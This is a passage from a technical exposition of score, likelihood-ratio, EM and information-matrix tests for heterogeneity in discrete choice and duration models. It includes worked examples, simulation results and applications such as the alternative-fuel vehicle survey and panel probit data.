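With several parameters, only the variances are restricted to be nonnegative, since a covariance can have either sign. Gu first computes the usual quadratic form in the projected scores. The scores also give estimates of the variances and covariances, and some of the estimated variances may be negative. Gu finds the closest admissible point, measuring distance with the covariance matrix of the scores, and subtracts the squared distance to that point from the quadratic form. When all the estimated variances are positive, nothing is subtracted and the statistic equals White's. Otherwise it is smaller.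 The test's critical values are also smaller than White's.

For two coefficients that vary independently, with uncorrelated projected scores, the null distribution is ¼χ²₀ + ½χ²₁ + ¼χ²₂. Its 5% critical value is 4.23, compared with 5.99 for the ordinary chi-squared test. If the coefficients may covary, the covariance adds one degree of freedom to each chi-squared term, giving ¼χ²₁ + ½χ²₂ + ¼χ²₃ in the simplest case. The critical value is then about 6.25 instead of 7.81. Correlation between the scores changes the weights. The weights become complicated as the number of parameters grows, but standard quadratic-programming software can compute the statistic.

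No single test is the most powerful against every combination of variances, so Gu's test is one of several reasonable choices. It also does not use the restriction that a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

Gu compared the test with White's in simulated panels, where each person supplies several observations. The model was a linear regression with two regressors. Each person's two coefficients were equal, and their shared value was drawn for each person from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.15. A third test, which Hashem Pesaran and Takashi Yamagata proposed in 2008, compares coefficients estimated separately for each person with the pooled estimate. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 samples in which each test rejected at the 5% level.

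| People | Observations per person | Pesaran–Yamagata | White's χ² test | Gu's C(α) test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 13.7 | 17.9 | 21.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 26.3 | 32.5 | 37.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| 200 | 50 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 80.0 |
| 200 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

With 100 people and 50 observations each, both White's test and Gu's rejected a true null in about 4.6% of samples, so the gap of nearly nine points is a gain in power. With 30 people, White's test rejected a true null less often than Gu's (4.1% against 5.4%), which explains part of the gap at that sample size. The advantage disappears once the sample is large enough for every test to reject.

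Gu also found that White's test does not always use the best score. Suppose a driver has y accidents, and the expected number, λ, depends on mileage. If individual rates vary around λ by a given percentage, the best test sums (y − λ)² − λ over drivers, which is the intercept component of White's test. If the standard deviation of the rates grows only with √λ, the best test divides each driver's term by λ, which gives high-mileage drivers less weight. In Gu's simulations with 500 observations, each test had more power against the kind of variation it was derived for. Without covariates, λ is the same for everyone, so the two tests are equivalent.

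### Likelihood-ratio tests against two types

An analyst could instead fit a mixture of two types, with a parameter for each type and a share π for the first, and compare its likelihood with that of the single-parameter model. But twice the gain in log-likelihood does not follow an ordinary chi-squared distribution under the null, because π can take any value without changing the fit if the two types are identical, and so can the second type's parameter if π is 1.

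Jin Seo Cho and Halbert White derived the distribution of the likelihood-ratio statistic for exponential and Weibull durations in 2010. *Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Censored Duration Models* (Kasahara, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2026) reviews their result. Suppose a tiny share of people leave unemployment at r times the common rate. Projecting and scaling the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that share gives a statistic Z(r). In large samples, the likelihood-ratio statistic behaves like the square of the largest positive value of Z(r) over a range of r that the analyst chooses.

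As r approaches 1, Z(r) approaches the C(α) statistic. The score test therefore covers only types that are close together, while the likelihood-ratio test also covers a small group far from everyone else. Covering these additional cases raises the critical value and makes it depend on the chosen range and the covariates, so the analyst has to simulate it.

The range must exclude groups that leave at half the common rate or less. With exponential durations and a common rate of 1, the likelihood ratio for a group with rate r and a person with duration y is r e^((1 − r)y), and its variance is finite only if r exceeds one half. Kasahara and colleagues point out that this condition has no economic justification, and that nobody has derived the distribution when the length of follow-up depends on a person's covariates.

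Other versions of the likelihood-ratio test avoid some of these problems. In 2001, Chen, Chen and Kalbfleisch proposed a modified version for finite mixtures. It also has a mixed chi-squared distribution, and Gu regards it as equivalent to the C(α) test in large samples but harder to compute. In 2018, Gu, Roger Koenker and Stanislav Volgushev developed a version that estimates the whole mixing distribution without assuming a number of types. Kasahara and colleagues report that Gu, Koenker and Volgushev found the large-sample critical values unlikely to control the test's size and recommended bootstrap values instead.

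### The EM test

Kasahara and colleagues keep the two-type mixture but test only for a difference between the types' rates. They fix one type's share, π, at 5%, 10% and so on up to 50%, and maximise the likelihood over the other parameters each time. They may then refine each solution with up to two steps of the EM algorithm. A penalty of 10 log(1 − |1 − 2π|) is zero for equal shares and falls without limit as either share approaches zero. The test statistic is twice the largest penalised gain in log-likelihood over the single-type model.

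The EM test's large-sample null distribution is ½χ²₀ + ½χ²₁, so its critical values need no simulation. Under the null, the statistic converges to the square of the C(α) statistic, with negative values set to zero before squaring. The EM test is therefore equivalent to a one-sided score test in large samples, and any reason to prefer it must come from its performance in smaller ones.

Kasahara and colleagues simulated Weibull durations with one covariate. About half were censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event occurred. With 5,000 simulated samples from a homogeneous population and a nominal size of 5%, the EM test rejected in 7.5% of samples of 100 people and 5.1% of samples of 500. Cho and White's test rejected too rarely, in 0.4% to 2.9% of samples of 500, depending on the range of r. The information-matrix test for variation in the rate rejected too often, in 8.3%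 of samples of 500 and still 5.9% of samples of 5,000 people.

They then let the rate vary in six ways. Five of the six distributions have the same standard deviation relative to their mean, so comparing those five shows the effect of shape. The table gives the percentage of samples of 1,000 people in which each test rejected, after each test is adjusted to have a size of exactly 5%. For the likelihood-ratio test, it gives the lowest and highest percentages over three ranges of r.

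| Distribution of rates | Standard deviation / mean | Skewness | EM test | Likelihood ratio | Information matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, wide | 0.45 | 0 | 72 | 65–71 | 43 |
| Two types of equal size | 0.45 | 0 | 50 | 45–51 | 22 |
| Gamma | 0.45 | 0.9 | 43 | 36–39 | 17 |
| Log-normal | 0.45 | 1.4 | 32 | 26–29 | 11 |
| 5% of people with 3.3 times the others' rate | 0.45 | 4.1 | 6 | 6–7 | 4 |
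| Uniform, narrow | 0.14 | 0 | 7 | 7–9 | 4 |

At this amount of variation, the shape of the distribution affects power, even though the score doesn't depend on it. The power of the EM test ranges from 72% to 6% among distributions with the same relative variance, and it is lowest for the most skewed. This is probably because the variation shows up in the very long durations of people with low rates. In the exponential example above, a duration of 6 contributes 14 to the score, while the shortest durations contribute at most 2. In the mixture where 5% of people have a high rate, the other 95% have a rate only about a tenth below the average, so very long durations are hardly more common than in a homogeneous population.

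A small, distant group is also where the likelihood-ratio test should do best, and it did slightly better than the EM test there. In a second set of simulations, where censoring depended on the covariates, the likelihood-ratio test's adjusted power against the fast 5% reached 11.8% with 5,000 people and the widest range of r, compared with 8.2% for the EM test. When variation was spread more evenly through the population, the EM test did about as well or better.

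The size adjustment favours the likelihood-ratio test because the adjustment requires knowledge of the true model, which an analyst does not have. Without the adjustment, the EM test rejected in 34% of samples and the likelihood-ratio test in 9% to 23%, with 500 people and two equal types.

Kasahara and colleagues used the two-sided version of the information-matrix test and estimated its variance from the outer products of the scores. The variance estimate is the more likely cause of the fall in power from 50% to 22%, since the two-sided rule reduced power by only eight points in the normal example. They did not include a one-sided score test with a better variance estimate, which should match the EM test in large samples with much less computation.

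Kasahara and colleagues also applied the tests to survival times for 103 patients in the Stanford heart transplant programme, using five sets of covariates. The EM test rejected homogeneity at the 1% level in all five. The likelihood-ratio test never rejected at the 5% level with the narrowest range of r, but usually did with wider ones. The information-matrix test rejected at the 5% level in four of the five. With so few patients, none of these p-values is accurate. When they took critical values from simulated samples of 100 people instead, the EM test still rejected at the 5% level in all five, but the information-matrix test rejected in only one. They present this as a sensitivity check, because their simulated data differed from the patients' data.

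### The number of types

None of these rejections shows how many types there are. The EM test's alternative has two types, but the test also rejected in 96% of samples of 5,000 people whose rates followed a gamma distribution, where no two people have the same rate. The score test doesn't show the number of types either, because its statistic does not depend on the mixing distribution.

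## What can the test see when each person makes one choice?

In the exponential and normal examples, the score test detects differences between people from how widely durations or measurements spread around their expected values. But a single choice between two options has an outcome y of 1 or 0, so the probability p of a 1 also fixes the variance at p(1 − p). Variation in preferences can therefore only change the average probability of choosing each option, and cannot make single choices more dispersed than that probability implies.

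### The binary logit formula

In the binary logit model, one person's score is (y − p)x and the Hessian is −p(1 − p)xx′. That person's contribution to White's matrix is therefore

H + ss′ = [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)] xx′.

The term in brackets is a squared residual minus its variance, as in the overdispersion tests for counts. But y² = y when y is 0 or 1, so the term simplifies:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

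The element for coefficients j and k is the sum of (y − p)(1 − 2p)x_j x_k over people. In a logit model, the score for any additional variable z is the sum of (y − p)z. The test therefore checks whether the utility function omits the variable (1 − 2p)x_j x_k.

This agrees with the earlier expansion of the average choice probability, in which variation in one coefficient changes the probability by about ½x²Vp(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Since a small increase d in utility changes the probability by p(1 − p)d, the variation has the same effect as adding ½V(1 − 2p)x² to the option's utility.

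For the 200 travellers, the single fit predicts 60.3 choices of route A in the ten-minute group, compared with 69 actual choices. In the thirty-minute group, it predicts 77.9, compared with 75. The ten-minute group contributes −1.8 to the statistic and the thirty-minute group contributes +14.5, because x² is nine times as large there and p is further from one half. The total is 12.7, with a standard error of 6.7 after allowing for the estimation of β, so the standardised statistic is 1.90. A one-sided 5% test rejects a common β, but White's two-sided test narrowly fails to reject it.

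Davidson and MacKinnon (1987), in *Testing for Consistency Using Artificial Regressions*, derive the contribution for any binary model in which the probability that y = 1 is F(x′β). The contribution is F″xx′/F when y = 1 and −F″xx′/(1 − F) when y = 0. For probit, they show that the test is the same as a test for errors whose variance depends on the squares and cross-products of the attributes. This makes sense because a person's utility is x′b + x′η + ε, and the unobserved part, x′η + ε, has variance 1 + x′Vx.

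Davidson and MacKinnon also point out that a probit model with a constant has one redundant element, the variance of the constant. If the constant varies, everyone's utility has the same amount of extra noise, which has the same effect on choice probabilities as shrinking the coefficients. In the logit model the redundancy is only approximate. The test variable for the constant is 1 − 2p, which is close to −½x′β when p is between about a quarter and three quarters. The model already contains x, so the test has little power against small variation in the constant.

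When p is exactly one half, 1 − 2p is zero. If half the population has a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −2, the average probability of choosing A is 50% at every x. The pooled estimate of β converges to zero, and a model with β = 0 gives exactly the right choice probabilities. The data look the same as if everyone had tossed a coin, so no test based on one binary choice per person can detect the difference in slopes, however large the sample.

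### McFadden and Train's artificial variables

With three options, the heterogeneity in the same population is easy to detect. If the options have x = −1, 0 and 1, people with a slope of 2 mostly choose the last and people with a slope of −2 mostly choose the first, so the average shares are 44%, 12% and 44%. The pooled slope is again zero by symmetry, but it now predicts a share of one third for each option.

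McFadden and Train turned this pattern into a test for multinomial logit. The analyst first fits the ordinary logit model and computes each option's probability p_j. For each attribute whose coefficient may vary, the analyst then finds the probability-weighted mean over the options, x̄ = Σ p_j x_j, and creates the artificial variable

z_j = ½(x_j − x̄)².

The last step is to add these variables to the logit model and test them jointly, for example by comparing twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of artificial variables that are linearly independent of the original ones. In the three-option example, x̄ = 0, so z is ½ for the outer options and 0 for the middle one. A positive coefficient on z raises the shares of the outer options.

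To see the link with White's test, let y_j be 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The score for one coefficient is the chosen option's x minus x̄, and the Hessian is −Σ p_j(x_j − x̄)². Hence

H + s² = Σ (y_j − p_j)(x_j − x̄)²,

which is twice the score for z. The artificial variables therefore test the diagonal elements of White's matrix. To test a covariance as well, one would add the product of two attributes' deviations from their means.

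With two options, x_1 − x̄ = (1 − p)(x_1 − x_2) and x_2 − x̄ = −p(x_1 − x_2), where p is the probability of option 1. Only differences between options affect a logit choice, and here the difference is

z_1 − z_2 = ½[(1 − p)² − p²](x_1 − x_2)² = ½(1 − 2p)(x_1 − x_2)².

This is the omitted variable of the binary model, apart from the factor ½, so the two tests coincide.

The artificial variables also help explain why the test's power was only 8.2% in one of McFadden and Train's simulated populations and 39.8% in the other. In the first population, the attribute with the varying coefficient was ½ or −½ for one option and zero for the other two. Since the coefficient's variance was 1, the variation changed the log-odds between options by less than 0.1. McFadden and Train remark that such variation is hard to distinguish from extra noise in utility. In the second population, the variation could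 change the log-odds by as much as 0.5.

Their paper also extends the test to a model that already has some random coefficients, to check whether other coefficients vary. They expect this version to have low power too, and advise using a significance level well above the usual 5%.

In other simulations, Zeng and Carter Hill (2010), in *Pretest Estimation in the Random Parameters Logit Model*, found that the score test had less power than the likelihood-ratio and Wald tests, which require fitting the random-coefficient model. They also studied fitting random coefficients only after a test rejected fixed ones. When they used the score test for this, the error of the resulting estimates diverged from that of the random-coefficient model as the variation in the coefficients grew.

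If the explanatory variables describe the chooser, such as age or education, each option has its own coefficients. The full test then has K(K − 1)L(L + 1)/4 elements for K options and L variables, by Amengual and colleagues' count, which is 60 for five options, a constant and two characteristics. An analyst can also test two options at a time, using only the people who chose one of the two. In *Supplemental Appendices for Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana (2024) simulated these pairwise tests with three options and two equal groups of people. When the groups' slopes for one characteristic were 2 and 4, the 5% test rejected in 89% of samples of 2,000 people. When the slopes were −2 and −6, it rejected in only 28%, perhaps because steep slopes leave few people whose choice is uncertain. The test on all three options together had more power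 than the pairwise tests.

### Demand for alternative-fuel vehicles

McFadden and Train applied their test to the survey of 4,654 Californians. Each respondent chose among six hypothetical vehicles, which differed in fuel (petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity), size, body type, price, running cost and other attributes. The ordinary logit model had 21 coefficients and a log-likelihood of −7,391.8. Adding artificial variables for twelve attributes raised the log-likelihood to −7,356.6. Twice the gain is 70.4, above the 5% critical value of 21.0, so the test rejected the hypothesis that all respondents shared the same coefficients.

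They then fitted a mixed logit model with normally distributed coefficients for the six attributes whose artificial variables had t-statistics above 1 in magnitude. The coefficient on an artificial variable z estimates the variance of the attribute's coefficient when that variance is small, so its square root should be close to the standard deviation in the mixed model if the approximation is good.

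| Attribute | Coefficient on z | t-statistic | Square root of the coefficient | Standard deviation in the mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 4.22 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Electric | 2.35 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Natural gas | 1.24 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Size | 21.58 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Availability of fuel stations | 0.67 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Luggage space | 3.87 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 7.6 |

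For five of the six attributes, the approximation gives much less variation than the mixed model, so it is more useful for deciding which coefficients to examine. David Brownstone and Kenneth Train had earlier fitted a series of mixed models to find varying coefficients and settled on four: electric, natural gas, size and luggage space. A single additional logit fit with the artificial variables was enough to identify all four, along with running cost and station availability. Letting these last two coefficients vary as well raised the mixed model's log-likelihood from −7,375.3 to −7,358.9.

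The procedure is easy to carry out with ordinary logit software. Pardoe (2007) posted a short script for one such package in *RPL/ML McFadden/Train specification test*. The script reproduced the published vehicle results, though not exactly.

The individual t-statistics are a weaker guide than the joint test. McFadden and Train warn that the artificial variables are not independent of one another and can also be significant because of unobserved attributes shared by several vehicles. When they tried other combinations of random coefficients, several fitted as well or slightly better, and some of these included attributes that the t-statistics had ruled out.

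The estimates for running cost suggest that not all the measured variation is in tastes. In the mixed model, the coefficient on running cost has a mean of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 4.5. Taken literally, a normal distribution with these values implies that about a third of drivers prefer a vehicle that costs more to run. McFadden and Train thought the random effects in the earlier four-coefficient model were also large enough to reflect correlation between unobserved attributes.

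Adding the artificial variables also changes the price coefficient from −0.19 to −0.42 and the running-cost coefficient from −0.77 to −1.14. Both move away from zero, as one would expect if the single-parameter fit had shrunk them.

Chesher and Santos Silva (2002), in *Taste Variation in Discrete Choice Models*, add terms to the logit model to approximate the choice probabilities that result when tastes vary across people and options. An analyst can fit this extended model with ordinary logit software, even with many options, and need not specify the distribution of tastes. The model yields estimates of the covariances of the taste variation and shows roughly how much the variation affects the other coefficients. The ordinary logit model is the special case without the added terms, so testing those terms checks for neglected heterogeneity. Chesher and Santos Silva suggest using the extended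 model to decide whether a full mixture model is worth the effort, and consider the extended model adequate on its own when the variation is moderate.

### How a flexible model hides the variation

Suppose x takes the values 1, 2 and 4, and half the population has a slope of 0 and the other half a slope of 2. The table gives the percentage who choose A at each value of x, and the percentage predicted by a single slope fitted to the choices of equal numbers of people at the three values.

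| x | People with slope 0 | People with slope 2 | Population | Single fit, β = 0.36 | Slope that would fit this value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 88 | 69 | 59 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 50 | 98 | 74 | 67 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 50 | over 99 | 75 | 81 | 0.27 |

The population's curve is almost flat beyond x = 2, and no single slope can reproduce it. The fitted model predicts too few choices of A at low x and too many at high x. With 100 people at each value of x, the one-sided 5% test for variation in the slope rejects a common slope in about 88% of samples.

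If the fitted model also includes a constant, utility is α + βx, and the two parameters can match all three percentages to within about two percentage points. The population is as divided as before, but the test now has very little misfit to detect.

| Utility in the fitted model | Largest error (percentage points) | Power with 300 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| βx | 10.1 | 88% | 230 |
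| α + βx | 1.9 | 13% | 6,400 |
| A separate utility for each x | 0 | none | no sample is large enough |

In the last row the model has three parameters for three percentages and fits them exactly. The residuals y − p then sum to zero at each value of x. Since (1 − 2p)x² is the same for everyone with that x, the test statistic is zero in every sample. Its variance is zero too, so the standardised statistic is 0/0. Amengual and colleagues note that the information-matrix test cannot be computed when the explanatory variables are dummies that divide the sample into categories, but can be if at least one of them is continuous.

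In the first row, the test's power comes from the assumption that utility is proportional to x. Identical people could produce the same data if their utility from A were 0.80 at x = 1, 1.05 at x = 2 and 1.10 at x = 4, so that further increases in x mattered less and less to them. The test would reject the single slope just as often for them. A non-logistic error distribution can also bend the curve.

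With one binary choice per person, the data show only the average probability of choosing A at each x. The test can detect variation in preferences only if that variation gives this curve a shape that the fitted model cannot reproduce. A more flexible utility function protects against false alarms from a wrong functional form, but it also absorbs the effect of real variation. An analyst may have other grounds for restricting the utility function. For instance, if the labels A and B are assigned at random, the model needs no constant, and leaving it out reduces the required sample in this example from 6,400 people to 230. Without such grounds, the analyst needs repeated choices by the same people.

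### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

With three or more options, the way people substitute between them can also reveal variation in tastes. In a logit model with common coefficients, the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available, so a new option takes share from the others in proportion to their existing shares. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives. If tastes vary, the population's choices can violate it even when each person's choices satisfy it.

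McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, use this in a test. The analyst fits the logit model to all the options, then removes one option, along with everyone who chose it, and fits the model again. If the model is correct, both estimates of β converge to the same value. The statistic is

(β̂_R − β̂_F)′ (V_R − V_F)⁻¹ (β̂_R − β̂_F),

where F denotes the full set of options, R the reduced set, and V_F and V_R are the estimated covariance matrices of the two estimates. McFadden and Hausman also propose testing against the nested logit model, which groups similar options and reduces to ordinary logit when a certain parameter equals one.

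Hahn, Hausman and Lustig (2017), in *Specification Test on Mixed Logit Models*, explain why varying coefficients make the two estimates differ. The people who chose the removed option are not a random sample, so removing them changes the distribution of tastes. If the removed option is to buy nothing, for example, the people who remain care more than average about the products' attributes.

Suppose three train routes save 0, 10 and 30 minutes, and again half the travellers have β = 0 and half have β = 2. A single slope fitted to all three routes is 0.52. Nearly everyone with β = 2 takes the fastest route. When the analyst removes that route and the travellers who chose it, 97% of the remaining travellers have β = 0, and the estimated slope falls to 0.05.

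*New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (Fok and Paap, 2019) compares estimates from pairs of options with those from the full set. It also proposes a GMM test that uses more pairs than are needed to estimate the coefficients. This test generally had more power in simulations.

These tests also lose their power when the model is too flexible. If each route has its own utility and every traveller faces the same three routes, the model fits the three shares exactly, and removing a route leaves the other utilities unchanged. Statistical Horizons, which teaches statistics courses, states the general rule that the property cannot be tested if the explanatory variables are categorical and the model includes all their interactions.

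Offering different sets of options to different people avoids this problem. In the route example, the utilities that exactly fit the three shares imply that 51% of travellers would choose the ten-minute saving if only the two slower routes were available. The true figure is 69%, because travellers with β = 2 can no longer take the fastest route and most of them switch to the next fastest. A survey that offered some people two routes and others three would reveal the discrepancy without any assumption about how utility depends on time.

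Even this discrepancy could arise without differences between people. McFadden and Train describe a model sometimes called "mother logit", in which the utility of each option may depend on the attributes of all the options. It can approximate any choice probabilities that vary continuously with the attributes. Their artificial variables have this form, since z_j depends on the other options through x̄. Identical travellers who value the ten-minute saving less when a thirty-minute saving is also available would produce the same shares of 51% and 69%. To attribute the difference to varying tastes, the analyst has to assume that a traveller's utility from one route does not depend on which other routes are available.

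## What is gained when each person makes several choices?

When each person makes several choices, the data show how many people choose A at each value of x and whether the same people keep choosing it. Once we know the attributes of the options, one of a person's choices helps predict the next if β varies across people, but not if everyone has the same β.

### Splitting a person's contribution

Suppose a person makes T binary choices, with attributes x_t, fitted probabilities p_t and residuals e_t = y_t − p_t. The person is now the unit of observation, because β is the same in all T choices. The person's log-likelihood is the sum over those choices, so the score is Σ e_t x_t and the Hessian is −Σ p_t(1 − p_t) x_t x_t′. Multiplying the score by its transpose gives a term for every pair of choices, including each choice paired with itself. The person's contribution to White's matrix is therefore

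Σ_t (1 − 2p_t) e_t x_t x_t′ + Σ_{t≠s} e_t e_s x_t x_s′.

The first sum contains the single-choice terms of the previous section, and the second contains products of residuals from different choices by the same person. An analyst who treats each choice as a separate observation obtains only the first sum.

If everyone has the same β, a person's residuals are independent and each product e_t e_s averages zero. Now let a person's parameters differ from the mean by η. For small η, this person chooses A with probability of about p_t + p_t(1 − p_t)x_t′η, so the average of e_t e_s over people is about

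p_t(1 − p_t) p_s(1 − p_s) x_t′V x_s.

The second sum therefore measures whether a person's residuals are correlated in the way that variation in β implies. If only the constant varies, some people favour A on every question, so the products of residuals are all positive on average. If a slope varies, the product is positive on average when x_t and x_s have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. A pair of questions contains no signal if one varies only the price, the other varies only the travel time, and the two coefficients vary independently, because x_t′V x_s is then zero.

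The correlation appears only if differences between people last from one question to the next. If each person drew a new β for every question, the residuals would be uncorrelated.

### A test that uses only the cross-products

To test for variation in one coefficient, the analyst can drop the single-choice terms and compute

Q = Σ_i Σ_{t<s} e_it e_is x_it x_is,

where i indexes people and the inner sum covers each pair of choices once. Under the null, the variance of Q is the sum of p_it(1 − p_it) p_is(1 − p_is) x_it² x_is² over the same pairs. Dividing Q by the square root of this variance gives a statistic Z, and a one-sided 5% test rejects when Z exceeds 1.645. People who made only one choice contribute nothing.

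*Generalized Score Test of Homogeneity for Mixed Effects Models* (Zhu and Zhang, 2006) gives the version for several varying coefficients, in which x_it′W x_is replaces x_it x_is and W describes the assumed pattern of variances and covariances. The paper also shows that the cross-products and the single-choice terms are uncorrelated under the null. The cross-products are uncorrelated with the score too, because when e_t e_s is multiplied by any one residual, at least one residual in the product appears only once and has mean zero. In large samples, the analyst can therefore treat the estimated β as the true value for the cross-products, but the single-choice terms need the adjustment for estimation.

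Jacqmin-Gadda and Commenges (1995), in *Tests of Homogeneity for Generalized Linear-Models*, used simulations to compare the full score test with a test based on the cross-products alone. They recommend the cross-product test because the full test also responds to excess dispersion unrelated to the clusters (here, the people).

### Two types and two questions

Suppose half the population chooses A with probability 0.8 on each of two questions, and the other half with probability 0.2. The table shows the percentage of people who give each pair of answers, and the percentage predicted by a model in which everyone has the same probability of choosing A.

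| Answers | First type | Second type | Population | Common probability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 64 | 4 | 34 | 25 |
| A, B | 16 | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| B, A | 16 | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| B, B | 4 | 64 | 34 | 25 |

On either question alone, half the population chooses A, so the pooled estimate is p = 0.5. The single-choice terms therefore vanish, and a test based on one answer per person has no power at any sample size.

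The pairs of answers reveal the two types. A person answers both questions alike with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.50 if everyone had the same probability. Each residual is +½ or −½, so the product is +¼ when the answers match and −¼ when they differ. Its average is

¼ × 0.68 − ¼ × 0.32 = 0.09.

This is also the variance across people in the probability of choosing A, since the two types' probabilities are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the mean, and 0.3² = 0.09.

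With two questions, the test amounts to checking whether the share of matching answers exceeds one half. That share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n under the null and √(0.68 × 0.32)/√n, or 0.466/√n, under the alternative. For 80% power in a one-sided 5% test, the number of people must satisfy

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.466) / 0.18]² ≈ 46.

These 46 people give 92 answers in total. If 92 different people had each given one answer, the data would contain no information about the types.

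### Why a flexible utility function cannot absorb the correlation

A flexible utility function can hide variation from the single-choice test by fitting the average choices exactly. But a utility function that is the same for everyone determines only the probabilities p_t and p_s. Given those, it predicts that a share p_t p_s of people will choose A on both questions. In the example, no common utility function can match both the 50% who choose A on each question and the 34% who choose it twice. Even a model in which an option's utility depends on every other option available cannot do this, because it still treats the two answers as independent. (Utility that depends on a person's earlier choices could, and a later section deals with such other sources of dependence.)

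In the earlier population, half the people have a slope of 0 and half a slope of 2, and x takes the values 1, 2 and 4. If the fitted model again has a separate utility for each x, and each person answers once at each x, the product of their two residuals averages 0.046, 0.048 and 0.060 for the three pairs of questions. The cross-product test for a varying slope then reaches 80% power with roughly 40 people.

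A flexible utility function also protects this test against false alarms. If the fitted probabilities are wrong by δ_t and δ_s, the average product changes by δ_t δ_s. The single slope fitted to this population gives probabilities that are too low by 10 percentage points at x = 1 and 7 points at x = 2. These errors add 0.007 to the average product for that pair, compared with 0.046 from the variation itself. In a large enough sample, a contribution of this size would be significant even if everyone were identical. Giving each value of x its own utility removes these errors. Unlike with single choices, the analyst doesn't have to give up power for this protection, provided that the sample is large relative to the number of parameters and no parameter is specific to one person.

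### Pairs grow faster than choices

A person who makes T choices provides T(T − 1)/2 pairs of choices. Two choices give one pair, and ten give 45. Each respondent in the Swiss route survey made nine choices, which give 36 pairs.

If p = 0.5 on every question and the probability of choosing A has variance v across people, the expected value of Z is 4v times the square root of the total number of pairs. In the 0.8/0.2 example, this is 0.36√n with two questions per person and 0.36√(3n) with three, so the required sample falls from 46 people to about 18.

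The effect can be seen over a wider range in a population with less variation. Suppose the two types choose A with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so that v is 0.01. The table gives the approximate sample sizes needed for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test.

| Questions per person | Pairs per person | People needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3,860 | 7,720 |
| 5 | 10 | 416 | 2,080 |
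| 10 | 45 | 102 | 1,020 |
| 20 | 190 | 29 | 580 |

Once people answer more than a few questions, the smallest detectable variance shrinks like 1/(T√n), where n is the number of people and T is the number of questions each one answers. Doubling the number of questions therefore lowers it about as much as quadrupling the number of people. A researcher who can collect 2,000 answers and wants to detect variation is better off asking 200 people ten questions each than asking 1,000 people two. But the smaller sample represents the population less well. A type that makes up 1% of the population would have about two members among the 200 people, and the normal approximation behind the table is already rough with 29.

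Hahn, Moon and Shi show that the single-choice terms become negligible as T, the number of choices per person, grows. When they scale the full statistic so that its variance converges to a constant, the variance of the single-choice part falls in proportion to 1/T. The full test and the cross-product test are therefore nearly the same under the null when T is large.

### Panel tests

Economists call repeated observations on the same people panel data. Their standard test for differences between individuals goes back to Breusch and Pagan (1980), in *The Lagrange Multiplier Test and its Applications to Model Specification in Econometrics*. They considered a linear regression in which each person has their own constant, drawn at random, and tested whether the variance of these constants is zero. As Bennala, Hallin and Paindaveine write it in *Pseudo-Gaussian and Rank-Based Optimal Tests for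 Random Individual Effects*, the statistic is

[nT / (2(T − 1))] × [Σ_i Σ_{t≠s} e_it e_is / Σ_i Σ_t e_it²]²,

where e_it is now the residual from an ordinary least-squares regression that pools everyone. Its numerator contains only cross-products. Under the null, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. In 1985 Yuzo Honda proposed a one-sided version, which takes the square root and rejects only when it is large and positive. In the 0.8/0.2 example, Honda's version has an expected value of about 0.36√n, the same as Z.

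Repeated observations also remove the need to know the noise variance, which limited the test in the earlier normal example. With two measurements per person, the covariance between them equals the variance of the individual means, whatever the noise variance is.

The linear version assumes that every residual has the same variance, but the variance of a binary choice, p(1 − p), changes with the attributes. Bennala and colleagues describe a 2002 statistic by Jeffrey Wooldridge that adds up each person's cross-products, then divides the sum of these totals by the square root of the sum of their squares. This allows the variance to differ between occasions. A version by Häggström and Laitila also allows the variance to differ between people.

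Several statisticians extended the test to generalised linear models, which include logit and probit. Bennala and colleagues list Hamerle's 1990 paper as the earliest extension. Commenges, Letenneur and colleagues (1994), in *Test of homogeneity of binary data with explanatory variables*, derived a score test for logistic regression with random effects that adds only simple calculations to the ordinary fit. They used it to check whether cognitive impairment among elderly people varied between areas after allowing for known risk factors. Each area corresponds to a person in a choice model, and its residents correspond to that person's choices. Commenges and Jacqmin-Gadda (1997), in *Generalized Score Test of Homogeneity Based on Correlated Random Effects Models*, allowed the random effects of different subjects to be correlated.

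The original Breusch–Pagan test covers only variation in the constant, such as differences in people's general preference for A. *Lagrange multiplier type tests for slope homogeneity in panel data models* extends it to all the coefficients of a linear regression, with variants for errors that are non-normal or correlated over time. Gu's one-sided test for panels, whose simulated power was reported earlier, also covers variation in slopes.

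Greene and McKenzie (2013) worked out the score test for a probit model in which each unit has its own constant in *LM Tests for Random Effects*. They used both the single-choice terms and the cross-products, and applied the test to German data on whether people in 887 households visited a doctor in each of seven years. The pooled probit fit gave a statistic of 244.2, compared with a 5% critical value of 3.84. Fitting the full random-effects model raised the log-likelihood from −3,760.5 to −3,396.4 and gave an estimated correlation of 0.43 between a household's errors in different years.

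Greene and McKenzie found no earlier application of the score test to this model, which surprised them because the test is so simple. The German result shows that unobserved differences between households persist, but these could be differences in health as well as in attitudes to doctors.

### Preferences that depend on the options people face

The derivation so far assumes that a person's parameters are unrelated to the attributes of the options. An experimenter can ensure this by assigning questions at random, but the assumption may fail in other data. For example, people who like route A for its scenery may have moved to places where A is also fast.

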